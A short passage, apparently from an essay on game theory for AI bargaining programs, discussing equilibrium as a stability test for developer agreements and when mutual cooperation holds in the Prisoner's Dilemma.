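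Equilibrium is also a useful test of stability, even if nobody expects agents to find one unaided. An agreement among developers to give their systems a common bargaining program is unlikely to last if one of them would gain by secretly deploying something else. A program that always cooperates fails this test, while one that cooperates only with exact copies passes. The result depends on whether the test assumes that players switch alone or together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation fails if each player assumes that it alone would switch, but passes if each thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to switch too.
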